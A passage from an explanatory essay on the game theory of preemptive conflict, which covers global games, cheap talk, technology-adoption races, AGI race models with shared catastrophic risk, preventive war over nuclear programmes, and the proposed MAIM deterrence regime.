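A small doubt is enough only if it is of the right kind. Suppose each government again has its own private value of peace, but all these values lie between 9.9 and 10.1, and a is still 6. No government would attack a peaceful rival, and each would strike only if it put the chance of being attacked at about 25% or more, so both can wait and peace survives. This happens even though the uncertainty is as small as in the global game and the payoffs are almost the same. In the global game, a low estimate of the shared value is also evidence that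 the rival's estimate is low, whereas a low private value is no evidence about the rival. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that fear leaves a single outcome when governments differ a great deal and independently, or when their estimates are closely linked.

### What peace requires under strategic risk

Chassang and Padro i Miquel model a lasting rivalry with a global game in each period. The value of peace varies from period to period, and each side gets a private estimate of it, with a small error, before deciding whether to attack. They study when peace can last as both the errors and the variation in the value of peace shrink to zero.

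With common knowledge of the payoffs (both sides know them, know that the other knows them, and so on), it is enough that F does not exceed P, because a government that expects peace runs no risk of attack. Under strategic risk, peace can last only if P is greater than F for each side and

(P₁ − F₁)(P₂ − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂),

where the numbers stand for the two sides. This is the condition for waiting to be risk-dominant. If the inequality runs the other way, immediate war is the only outcome. The preemptive incentives multiply because each side's fear feeds on the other's: a government whose rival has much to gain from preempting has more reason to preempt.

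For equal rivals the condition becomes P > F + W − S. When a is 6 and each side values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, peace must be worth at least 0.8 a period with common knowledge and more than 1.4 under strategic risk. In the running example it is worth 1, so peace can last with common knowledge but not under strategic risk. As the errors vanish, a side is almost never caught waiting while the other strikes, but the payoff for being caught still determines whether the outcome is peace or war.

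Extra weapons on both sides therefore help under strategic risk only if they lower F + W − S. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, the sides fight over a prize, and each side's share depends on its relative strength. A surprise attack makes the attacker's weapons count for more and the victim's for less.

In an invented example, the prize is worth 10. Each of an attacker's weapons counts as one and a half, and each of a surprised victim's counts as half. A side loses 6 if it faces the equivalent of more than 15 weapons.

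| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | Peace must be worth: common knowledge | Peace must be worth: strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 10 to 15 | 7.5 | 5 | −3.5 | 7.5 | 16 |
| 15 to 30 | 7.5 | −1 | −3.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Over 30 | 1.5 | −1 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

In the second row, surprise is just enough to make an attack devastating. A victim loses heavily and an attacker doesn't, so both sides have a strong reason to attack first. In the last row, even a surprised victim can devastate the attacker, and peace is safer than it was with hardly any weapons. If peace is worth 12, two sides that arm steadily will pass through a dangerous range between 10 and 15 weapons.

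Unequal strength can let peace last where it could not between equals. Suppose both sides have 12 weapons and one of them then builds an overwhelming force. The weak side will now lose everything whether it strikes first or not, so it has no reason to preempt, and the right-hand product falls to zero. Only the strong side's temptation to attack remains. Its F is 10, the whole prize, so a peace worth 12 can last. With common knowledge, the same build-up only does harm, because it raises F. If the weak side had 40 weapons instead of 12, they would do enough damage even after a surprise attack to cut the strong side's F to 4. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that outsiders who arm the weaker side until the two are equal may be making a mistake.

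Outsiders may also stop the fighting and impose a settlement. Under common knowledge, a promise to do this after some delay makes war more likely, since it spares the attacker most of a long and painful conflict. Under strategic risk, the promise also makes waiting less frightening, because the outsiders would rescue the victim of an attack. The promise helps if the settlement is worth less than the attacker's payoff from continued war, plus the payoff from a joint war, minus the victim's payoff. Suppose the settlement is worth 0.5 a period to each side, while continued war gives the attacker 0.2 and the victim −0.6, or 0 to each if both attacked at once. The sum is then 0.8, so the promise helps, and the sooner the outsiders come the better. If the victim has recovered to −0.1 by the time they arrive, the sum is only 0.3, and the promise does harm. Intervention therefore suits wars in which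 the victim's position keeps getting worse.

### What both sides can see

The global-games argument requires a government at the cut-off to think its rival's estimate is as likely to be lower than its own as higher. Good public information undermines this assumption. If both governments have read the same reliable report and one then gets a pessimistic private estimate, it will doubt that estimate and assume its rival's is less pessimistic. It will no longer see an even chance of attack, and the cut-off may stop moving.

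In an example from Morris and Shin, two players each decide whether to invest, and each player's best choice depends on the other's only if an uncertain payoff lies between 0 and 1. If the public information has a standard error of 1, there is a single equilibrium as long as the standard error of private estimates is no more than about 2.7. If the public error is 0.1, the private error must be below about 0.034. Above these limits, there can again be several equilibria.

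So players are sure to choose the risk-dominant outcome only if their private information is much better than the public information. Yildiz's MIT lecture notes, *Global Games*, show that if both improve together at suitable rates, the cut-off can end up anywhere in the disputed range, depending on the content of the public information. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* shows that with more than two players or actions, vanishing errors still leave a single outcome, but which one may depend on the exact shape of the error distribution.

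Chassang and Padro i Miquel's condition therefore applies most safely to rivals who rely mostly on their own secret intelligence. An inspection report that both sides read, and know the other has read, might sustain a peace that would fail if each side had gathered the same facts alone. When public information is bad news, it is just as effective in leading both sides to strike together.

### Talk that calms and talk that inflames

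Aumann's objection to talk was that every player wants the other to wait, so every player will promise peace. Talk can still work in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race because governments also differ in how much they want to avoid a mismatch. Governments with very cheap weapons will arm in any case and only want the rival not to. Those with expensive weapons also mainly want the rival not to arm. Those in between care most about matching the rival's choice, and will accept a greater risk that it arms in return for knowing what it will do.

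In the equilibrium they construct, governments whose weapons costs fall in the middle range send a hawkish message and all the others send a dovish one. If both messages are hawkish, neither government arms. If one is hawkish and the other dovish, both governments arm. If both are dovish, governments with very cheap weapons arm and the rest do not. Two dovish messages prove that neither government is in the middle group, and without that group, fear of the governments with very cheap weapons does not spread to those with expensive ones.

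In the earlier case, d is 100 and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 90. If about one government in 660 would arm against an unarmed rival, every government arms when they cannot talk. When they can, governments with costs between 8.75 and 10 send the hawkish message, and neither side arms in 79% of pairings. Sending a message does not itself change a government's payoff, and the dovish messages are sometimes lies. Baliga and Sjöström compare the liars to Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep.

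Talk works this well only if born aggressors are very rare, and there is always another equilibrium in which nobody listens. Baliga and Sjöström add that their results on talk do not apply to decisions to start a war when the perceived first-strike advantage is large, because governments may then want to attack even a peaceful rival. Waiting is also most dangerous when that advantage is large.

A third party can make conflict more likely just by talking. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* adds an extremist who knows how hawkish country A's leader really is, wants A to be aggressive, and can speak in public. The extremist provokes only when A's leader is a moderate who would otherwise stay peaceful but can be frightened into aggression. Country B hears the provocation and expects A to turn aggressive, so B will probably choose aggression too. A's leader, who has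 to decide at the same moment, can foresee this and turns aggressive out of fear. One of the paper's examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, shortly before the Second Intifada.

Even the extremist's silence does damage, because B infers from it that A's leader is not one of those moderates. They would have kept the peace, so B has less reason to trust A than if the extremist did not exist. Every type of leader in both countries ends up worse off, including the most hawkish. A pacifist with the same knowledge cannot help in a conflict driven by fear, because he would send the soothing message whatever he knew and nobody would learn anything from it.

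The two leaders may not be able to rely on an agreement to ignore the extremist, because a leader would propose one whether or not he meant to keep it, as in Aumann's argument. A proposal from B might therefore look like a trick. If B's leader gains enough popularity at home by answering a provocation with force, a hawkish reply becomes the only equilibrium and no such agreement can hold.

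## Why races to act first end too early, even when failure would harm everyone

So far each side has only had to choose whether to strike, but often it must also choose when. Weapons and technologies tend to get cheaper or more reliable with time, so even a side that intends to act has a reason to wait. Economists who studied this choice for firms found that the fear of coming second can make a firm act so early that it gains little from being first.

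### Moving just before the other side

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two firms that can each adopt a new technology once. The cost of adopting it falls over time, and each firm sees immediately when the other adopts. The first to adopt earns extra profits until the second follows.

Suppose a firm that leads at time t earns 2t, up to t = 10, and a firm that follows earns 4. A firm with no rival would move at t = 10 and earn 20. But if a rival plans to move at t = 10, a firm can move at 9.9 and earn 19.8 instead of 4. The rival can foresee this and plan to move at 9.8, and so on. The undercutting stops at t = 2, where leading earns 4, the same as following. Before then, a firm would rather follow. So one firm moves at t = 2, and both earn 4. If they had tossed a coin for the right to lead at t = 10, each could have expected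 12.

In *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, Smirnov and Wait (2013) describe how the leader enters much earlier than a monopolist would and so loses all the gains from leading. The follower is no worse off. The waste comes from the leader paying a high price for an immature technology just to stay ahead.

The reason the firms keep to this date is less obvious. If both moved at t = 2, they would collide, and if one could count on the other to wait, it would hold out for more than 4. In *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, Steg (2016) addresses this by dividing time into short periods and then making them ever shorter. Suppose a collision gives each firm 0 and nobody has moved by t = 6, when leading is worth 12. Each firm then moves with a probability of two-thirds. A firm that moves gets 12 one time in three and 0 otherwise, an average of 4, so it has gained nothing by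 waiting past t = 2. As the periods shrink, the first move comes at t = 2, each firm makes it half the time, and the risk of a collision there disappears.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found an exception. If the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date. Suppose that by t = 15 the technology is so cheap that adopting together pays each firm 22. Leading is never worth more than 20, so neither firm has a reason to adopt alone earlier. If adopting together paid only 15, a firm could do better by moving alone at t = 10, and the undercutting would start again. When adopting together pays 22, there are two equilibria, waiting and racing early, much as in a stag hunt. According to Smirnov and Wait, Fudenberg and Tirole thought that firms would naturally settle on the equilibrium that is better for both. This argument relies on payoff dominance, so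 the same doubts apply here.

Undercutting also depends on firms being able to change their plans. In an earlier model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, firms commit to adoption dates at the start, so neither can react to the other. One adopts early and the other late. A binding timetable would therefore stop the race to t = 2, but no one can hold rival states to one.

### When progress is secret

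In these models each side knows exactly how much leading is worth to the other. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) instead models two firms that work on an innovation in secret. The value of each firm's innovation grows in random jumps that only that firm sees. Staying in the race costs money, and either firm can end it at any time by patenting what it has.

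Suppose a firm's innovation is worth 10 now and would be worth 20 in a year, but the firm gets 4 if its rival patents first. Waiting is better if the chance that the rival patents within the year is below 62.5%. Early in the race, the rival has probably found little, so the risk is small. Later, a rival that still hasn't patented may need only one more lucky advance before it does. Each firm therefore patents once its innovation's value passes a threshold that falls over time.

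The race ends sooner on average if progress is public. A firm that sees its rival getting close lowers its own standard, the rival sees this and does the same, and both drop immediately to a level that firms with secret progress would approach only gradually. Secrecy slows this down because neither firm knows when it needs to act to preempt the other. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion for rivals whose existence is secret until they move.

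Doubt had the opposite effect in the global games, where a government's own estimate was evidence about its rival's. Here, a firm can't infer anything about its rival's progress from its own.

Even with secrecy, the race usually ends too early. Hopenhayn and Squintani compare competing firms with a team that pools its information and shares the profits. Late in the race, the firms stop at values where the team would continue. If a firm's progress affects only its own payoff, this is true throughout the race.

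A larger prize need not make the race end even earlier. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that stronger patent rights can delay patenting when research is costly compared with developing the result. Stronger rights raise the value of both what a firm has now and what it might have after another year's work, so the firm may choose to wait.

### A disaster that both sides suffer

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race to act first won't slow down even if moving too early could ruin everyone. His example is the race between states to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. If the system fails to share human aims, the disaster harms both the side that deployed it and the side that held back.

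Let V be the value of a working system, q the chance that it is safe, K the cost of deploying it and D the damage that each side suffers if it isn't safe. The follower gets a share s of the value. On average,

leading pays (1 − s)qV − (1 − q)D − K,

following pays sqV − (1 − q)D.

The expected damage, (1 − q)D, appears in both lines. When a side subtracts one from the other to decide whether it would rather lead or follow, the damage drops out. Leading is better whenever V is above

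K / ((1 − 2s)q).

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. His survival threshold is the value above which leading brings an expected gain instead of a loss:

(K + (1 − q)D) / ((1 − s)q).

Suppose that deployment costs 10, that it succeeds half the time and that the follower gets no share. The preemption threshold is then 20, regardless of D, the harm from a disaster. The survival threshold is 120 if D is 100 and 1,020 if D is 1,000, so a worse disaster widens the range between the two thresholds. Tan calls this range the "suicide region" because a side in it deploys a system even though it expects a loss. At V = 100 and D = 100, for example, the expected payoff is −10 from leading and −50 from following.

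A planner who cared about both sides would count the damage twice, once for each side, and wait until V reached 220 in the first case or 2,020 in the second. So even a side that would not deploy if it expected to lose by it would deploy too early.

Tan assumes that safety research raises q quickly at first and then more slowly. He compares the two payoffs at a single moment, but one can also put his learning curve into Fudenberg and Tirole's game. If V and D stay at 100 and each further year of research removes about a tenth of the remaining risk, leading becomes better than following once q passes 10%, which takes about a year. The side that deploys breaks even when q reaches 55%, after eight years, and the two sides together break even at 70%, after twelve. If each side can only try to deploy just before the other, the race ends after one year, with a 90% chance of disaster.

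The damage from a failure, D, cancels out of the choice between leading and following only if the system is equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it. A side that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has a further reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium is D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success. If a side gives itself a 50% chance of success and its rival 40%, and D is 100, the premium is 10. That offsets the whole cost of deploying, so the side would rather lead than follow even if the system is worth very little. A larger D raises the premium, so a side that expects a worse disaster deploys sooner. Tan interprets statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI this way, because each has justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others.

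If both sides believe that they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. Under the same formula, a side that believes it is less safe should wait longer. If it rates its own chance at 40% and its rival's at 50%, it should not try to lead until V reaches 50, well above the 20 or 25 that would apply if the two were equally safe. Honest comparison of safety work could therefore slow one of the racers, but that racer would have to accept evidence that it is the less safe one.

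Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of catastrophe, would slow the race. Such an accident would make governments think D is larger, and D doesn't affect the preemption threshold. With a saviour premium, thinking so would speed them up. But both sides might also learn from the accident that their systems are less reliable than they thought. If q falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the preemption threshold rises from 20 to 40. This delays them, but the survival threshold rises much more, from 120 to 340.

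### Whether the rival will deploy anyway

Tan compares only leading and following. A side that waits becomes the follower, so someone always deploys and waiting makes neither side safer. He defends this choice by saying that his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default.

In his comparison with nuclear weapons, he assumes that a side that holds back in a standoff survives and gets about 0. The threshold for a first strike then rises with D and has the same formula as the survival threshold. AGI differs in the model because holding back does not preserve the status quo.

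Suppose instead that neither side has to deploy and that each gets 0 if both wait. If both deploy at once, let chance decide which one leads. With V and D both at 100, one side's payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −50 |
| Deploy | −10 | −30 |

This is a stag hunt. The preemptive incentive, W − S, is 20 and would still be 20 if the damage from a disaster, D, were 1,000, so Tan is right about the column in which the rival deploys. But P − F, the loss from deploying against a rival that waits, includes the full expected damage, so the same change in D would raise it from 10 to 460.

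The entire suicide region is a stag hunt of this kind, because deploying alone there brings an expected loss and waiting together does not. With the payoffs in the table, the striking threshold is one third, which is below one half, so deploying is risk-dominant. A lower V or a higher D can reverse this.

| Cost of disaster | Following beats leading below | Waiting is the safer choice below | Deploying alone pays above |
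|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | V = 20 | V = 87 | V = 120 |
| 1,000 | V = 20 | V = 687 | V = 1,020 |

Once joint waiting is possible, a worse disaster does deter deployment. The range in which waiting is the safer choice widens from 87 to 687, while Tan's preemption threshold stays at 20. These results are consistent because the size of the disaster hardly affects a side's choice when it is nearly certain that its rival will deploy, but can decide that choice when it has real doubts.

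Tan's evidence does not establish how sure governments are of the danger. He points out that the American and Chinese efforts sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of catastrophe, and that OpenAI disbanded a safety team in 2024. His model predicts such behaviour. But governments would also behave this way if they thought the danger was slight, or if both would rather stop but each expected the other to continue.

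### When mutual caution is an equilibrium

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study the decision at an earlier stage, when two countries choose how fast to develop AGI. Each can take a cautious path or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI first, and each has an even chance if they move at the same speed. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to win. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c.

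Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, and a cautious country has a 25% chance of winning against an accelerating one. Two cautious countries each have a 50% chance, so each can expect 60. If one of them accelerates, its chance rises to 75%, which adds 20 to its expected prize. This increase is the racing gain, g. In general, g = (½ − x)(A − B), where x is a cautious country's chance of winning against an accelerating one, and A and B are the winner's and loser's prizes.

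Abraham and colleagues show that mutual caution is an equilibrium if c is larger than g. Otherwise the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, P is 60, F is 80 − c, W is 60 − c and S is 40 − c.

| Shared cost c | Game | p* | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Prisoner's dilemma | None | Accelerating |
| 30 | Stag hunt | 0.33 | Accelerating |
| 40 | Stag hunt | 0.5 | Neither |
| 100 | Stag hunt | 0.8 | Caution |

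Caution is the safer, or risk-dominant, choice only if c is more than 2g, because P − F is c − g and W − S is g. This is twice the level at which caution first becomes an equilibrium. Between g and 2g, an agreement is possible, but moderate doubt would be enough to break it. The striking threshold, 1 − g/c, gets closer to one as c grows but never reaches it. A country that is sure its rival will accelerate does best to accelerate too, however large c is, because its own caution can no longer prevent the damage, so Tan's cancellation still holds in that case.

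If a race by both countries is more dangerous than a race by one, the cost of the joint race must exceed 2g for caution to be risk-dominant. The cost of a lone race does not affect the test. If the other country is equally likely to accelerate or be cautious, a country has a 50% chance of suffering that cost whichever it chooses, because a lone race occurs whenever the two choose differently.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the danger. If they don't, one country's alarm can partly offset the other's calm. Suppose g is 20, and one country estimates the harm at 100 and the other at 30. Multiplying the two countries' losses, as Harsanyi and Selten do for unequal players, gives 80 × 10 = 800 for leaving mutual caution and 20 × 20 = 400 for leaving the joint race, so caution is risk-dominant. But if the calmer country estimates the harm at 15, which is less than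 g, it will accelerate whatever the other does, and the alarmed country, knowing this, will accelerate too.

The two countries may also have many chances to change course before AGI arrives. In a second version of the model, AGI arrives with a fixed probability in each round, and until then each country earns a return from its ordinary AI work. Caution can then last even in a prisoner's dilemma, if a country that breaks the agreement faces an endless race afterwards. Suppose c is only 10, and in each round before AGI arrives two cautious countries earn 2 each, two racing countries earn 1 each, and a country that races alone earns 4. If the chance of arrival is 5% a round, keeping the agreement is worth 98 in all and breaking it is worth about 73. If the chance is 50%, keeping it is worth 62 and breaking it 62.5. The punishment is the same in both cases, but in the second there is probably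 too little time left for it to outweigh the gain from breaking the agreement.

The threat also works only if each country can detect when the other speeds up. Abraham and colleagues therefore consider verification necessary for cooperation, even when both governments agree that the danger outweighs the prize.

### How likely disaster must be

People arguing about AI online have used a still simpler game, in which the key number is the probability of disaster. If neither side builds superintelligence, each gets 0. If one side builds it, either both sides suffer disaster or the builder wins and the other side loses. If both build it, each is equally likely to finish first.

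Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. A side that expects its rival to hold back should do the same if the probability of disaster is above 10%. At exactly 10%, the expected loss from disaster (0.1 × 9) equals the expected gain from winning (0.9 × 1). A 10% risk is not enough for an agreement, however, because holding back becomes risk-dominant only at 2/11, or about 18%. At a risk of 15%, each side would keep an agreement only if it thought the chance of the other cheating was below 37%.

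The pain of losing changes the second figure but not the first, because a side cannot lose if its rival holds back. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, holding back is the safer choice only when the risk of disaster is above 25%. If losing is as bad as disaster itself, the risk must be above 40%. A government that dreads its rival's victory may therefore be right that stopping is too dangerous, but wrong to call the race a prisoner's dilemma. It lacks assurance that its rival will hold back, which better inspection could supply.

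### When one side's caution can protect both

In the games so far, holding back does nothing to prevent the disaster if the rival goes ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* drops this assumption. In this model, pausing means prioritizing safety until the work is safe. A state that pauses progresses more slowly but may still reach superintelligence first. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

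The 15% is an assumption based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. The unit of measurement is the value of a safe victory. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for the cost of catastrophe if the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology.

When the potential damage is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if it is sure that the other will race. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, no amount of damage makes a state do this. The results differ because a pausing state here still has an 18% chance of beating a racing one, and would prevent the catastrophe if it won. When the potential damage is large enough, that chance of preventing the catastrophe is worth more to a state than the better chance of winning it would get by racing.

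Pausing becomes risk-dominant when the loss from a catastrophe reaches about 2.9, near the lower end of the range that makes the game a stag hunt. A state then expects to lose 0.44 if both race, so pausing can be the safer choice even if the catastrophe falls far short of extinction. These figures depend on the 15%, and on the states being equally strong and weighing the loss correctly.

A different problem arises when one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both make the same choice. If the harm from catastrophe is set at 2 or 3, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, because it has a good chance of winning safely. The laggard races, because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which makes the risk of catastrophe worth taking. The paper calls this "Subversion". An alarming report about the dangers of AI would do little good here if only the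 leader believed it, since the leader is already pausing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* argues that governments are coming to see catastrophe as more harmful. It cites opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how much supremacy a government would give up to avoid the danger, which is what the thresholds measure. A government can fund a safety institute and still race.

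### Liability, shared prizes and monitoring

One of Tan's two proposals for changing the payoffs is to impose a penalty on the side that deploys an unsafe system, but not on the follower. This penalty does not cancel, so it raises the preemption threshold. The penalty must be 2D to raise the threshold to the level a planner would choose. In the example with a disaster of 100, a penalty of 200 raises the threshold from 20 to 220.

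Tan concludes that this eliminates the suicide region, but that is true only if the region is measured against the planner's threshold. The deploying side must now bear the penalty as well as its own share of the disaster, which raises its survival threshold from 120 to 320. Between 220 and 320, it would still deploy at an expected loss to itself because it fears that the rival would deploy first. Deployment would no longer be a loss for the two sides combined, because the penalty is money that someone else receives.

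Nobody could collect such a penalty after a global catastrophe, and no developer could deposit twice the catastrophe's cost in advance. Tan accepts both points. He suggests deposits or catastrophe bonds that a developer would forfeit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. He thinks they would be most useful against disasters that people would survive. In his formula, however, a developer pays the penalty only when the system fails. If a developer is certain to lose its deposit when it deploys without a certificate, a deposit of 100 has the same effect in the example as a penalty of 200 paid half the time. The scheme then depends on how good the certificate is, since a developer that has one forfeits nothing.

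Tan also proposes guaranteeing the follower a share of the value. A "windfall clause", a promise to hand over part of any enormous profits from AI, would be one way to guarantee this. For the preemption threshold to reach 220, the follower must get about 45% with a disaster of 100, and 49.5% with a disaster of 1,000. At 50%, leading is never better than following. Sharing has an advantage over the penalty, because at 45% the leader's survival threshold is also 220, so nobody deploys at an expected loss.

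A promise to share is hard to enforce. The holder of a decisive capability could refuse to give the follower its 45%, and the follower would be no better protected than one of Fearon's gunslingers. The promise is easier to believe if the sharing starts early or if the follower keeps some means of retaliation.

Both remedies can be far smaller if the rival might not deploy. In the stag hunt above, with V and D at 100, the striking threshold was one third. A penalty of 20, a tenth of what Tan's rule requires, raises it to 0.57, and a follower's share of 20% raises it to two thirds. Either change makes waiting the safer choice. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, leaving the loser with 30% of the winner's prize lowers the cost at which a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium from 1.6 to 0.8. It also lowers the cost at which each state would pause whatever the other does from 8.9 to 5.9.

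Tan expects monitoring to help at first. A side that knows its rival is years from deploying anything can ignore the preemption threshold and finish its safety work. But reliable monitoring would also show when the rival was about to finish. The side that was behind would then know it had little time left and might rush to deploy an unsafe system. Hopenhayn and Squintani likewise find that rivals who can see each other's progress stop sooner. Tan therefore wants monitoring only together with a shared prize, so that the side that is behind has something to lose by rushing.

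## Attacking before a rival's capability is complete

A side that is losing a race can also attack the leader's programme before it is finished. The leader may have threatened nobody, but it can't commit now to how it will use the finished weapon, and its rival knows this. In the earlier games, a side that waited endangered nobody. Here, the leader's waiting lowers the value of peace to its rival, P, until it falls below F, the value of attacking.

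### A promise that nobody can enforce

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why two sides can fail to agree even when they know everything about each other. A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one of them will have good reason to break it later.

Suppose two states have 100 to divide in each of two periods and can fight in either. The winner takes everything that remains, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The stronger state would win a war in the first period with probability 0.8, but its rival is building a weapon that will cut this to 0.1 in the second.

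The declining state, which is still stronger, can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 from attacking now. To keep the peace, its rival can offer at most the whole 100 in the first period. In the second period the rival could get 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 by fighting and will accept nothing less, which leaves 20 for the declining state. Waiting is worth at most 100 + 20 = 120, which is less than 150, so the declining state attacks.

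Both states would do better with a split of 160 to 40 than with a war today, from which the rival can expect only 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. But to reach 160, the declining state would need 60 in the second period, when its rival could get 80 by force instead of the agreed 40.

If the weapon cut the declining state's chance of winning only to 0.5, the rising state could expect just 40 from fighting in the second period. The declining state could then keep 60, so waiting would be worth up to 160 and a peaceful deal would exist. The threshold for such a deal is a 0.4 chance of winning. Even above it, the terms can be harsh: at 0.5, the rising state has to give up at least 90 of the first 100. If surprise also raised the declining state's chance of winning today from 0.8 to 0.85, attacking would be worth 160, as much as the most it could get by waiting.

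When a rivalry lasts longer, smaller shifts in power can lead to war. Suppose the rivalry never ends and each side values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, so that everything still to be divided is worth 1,000. A single drop in the declining state's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.75 is now enough for war, because attacking yields 790 and waiting yields at most 784. But a decline of 0.03 a period need never provoke an attack, even if it continues for 23 periods and brings the chance of winning down to about 0.1, because the rising state can concede enough at each step to make one more period of peace worthwhile. The risk of war therefore depends on how far power shifts before the two sides can adjust their terms.

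### Attacking on suspicion

The rising state could avoid the attack by not building the weapon. In the first example, a state that builds and is certain to be attacked ends up with 30, less the cost of the weapon, so it has no reason to start. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, show more generally that when everyone can see who is arming, the threat of preventive war deters any arming large enough to provoke one. Wars happen because a state may hope to finish the weapon in secret, and its rival, knowing this, may attack without proof that it is arming.

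In the same example, attacking can be the stronger state's better choice even if a secret weapons programme is less likely than not. Without a programme, the stronger state's chance of winning stays at 0.8 and peace can be worth up to 170 to it. With one, peace is worth at most 120. Attacking yields 150, so it is better whenever the chance of a programme is above 40%. If states attacked at an accurately estimated 41%, nearly three attacks in five would hit a state that was building nothing.

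Easier wars make such mistakes more common. If the stronger state lost nothing by fighting, attacking would yield 160, and it would be justified in attacking if it believed there was just over a 20% chance that its rival was arming. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to be fought against states that aren't arming. Their main example is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq.

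A government must also judge how close a rival's programme is to completion. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that works on a bomb over many periods while its opponent gets imperfect reports of its progress. The opponent has good reason to delay an attack while success looks distant, because the programme may fail on its own.

Suppose the opponent would lose 200 if the weapon were finished and 30 if it attacked, an attack would end the programme, and the programme has a 10% chance each year of collapsing on its own. Waiting a year avoids an expected loss of 3, but if the weapon is completed in that year, the opponent loses 170 more than it would have by attacking. It should therefore wait only while the chance of completion within the year is below about 1.8%. No intelligence service can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3%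 chance, so in practice the decision may depend on how much a government trusts its analysts.

### Three nuclear cases

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Some Americans wanted to fight before the Soviet Union caught up, and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for a time that the West should threaten war to impose international control of atomic energy. In August 1950, even after the Soviet test, US navy secretary Francis Matthews proposed in a public speech starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned the speech, and President Truman told Americans days later that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

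Morality was only part of the reason the United States did not attack. NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, judged that an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia. An attack was therefore worth much less than the number of American bombs suggested. The government also did not know how long it had before the Soviet Union built a bomb. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

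In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it could start operating. The Israeli government said that Iraq would have used it to make bombs. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid backfired. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons, and French staff and international inspectors would have been watching it. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a determined programme. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein gave much more money and political backing to a secret effort to enrich uranium.

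Defenders of the raid answer that Iraq had to start again by a harder route and still had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted its work in 1991. Both accounts can be true, because an attack can delay a programme by destroying what it has built and also speed it up by convincing the government that it needs a bomb. The net effect remains in dispute because nobody can observe what Iraq would have done if it had kept its reactor.

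In June 2025, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders, and the United States then bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, estimated that when the attacks began Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by months, while the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years.

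Iran then restricted the inspectors' access, and in November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify the stockpile since the attacks. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. The 2025 bombing had wrecked much of the equipment, but it had also left outsiders unable to track the most important material. An attack may therefore lower the chance that a weapon is near completion while making every later estimate of that chance less reliable.

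### Sabotage as a standing threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace between AI powers. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. If a state sought sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres.

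Hendrycks and colleagues give rivals two reasons to act against a state building a superintelligence. The state could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They think sabotage is easy enough that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the AI powers' position. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats such a regime as a possible default. It cites nuclear precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic research and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme.

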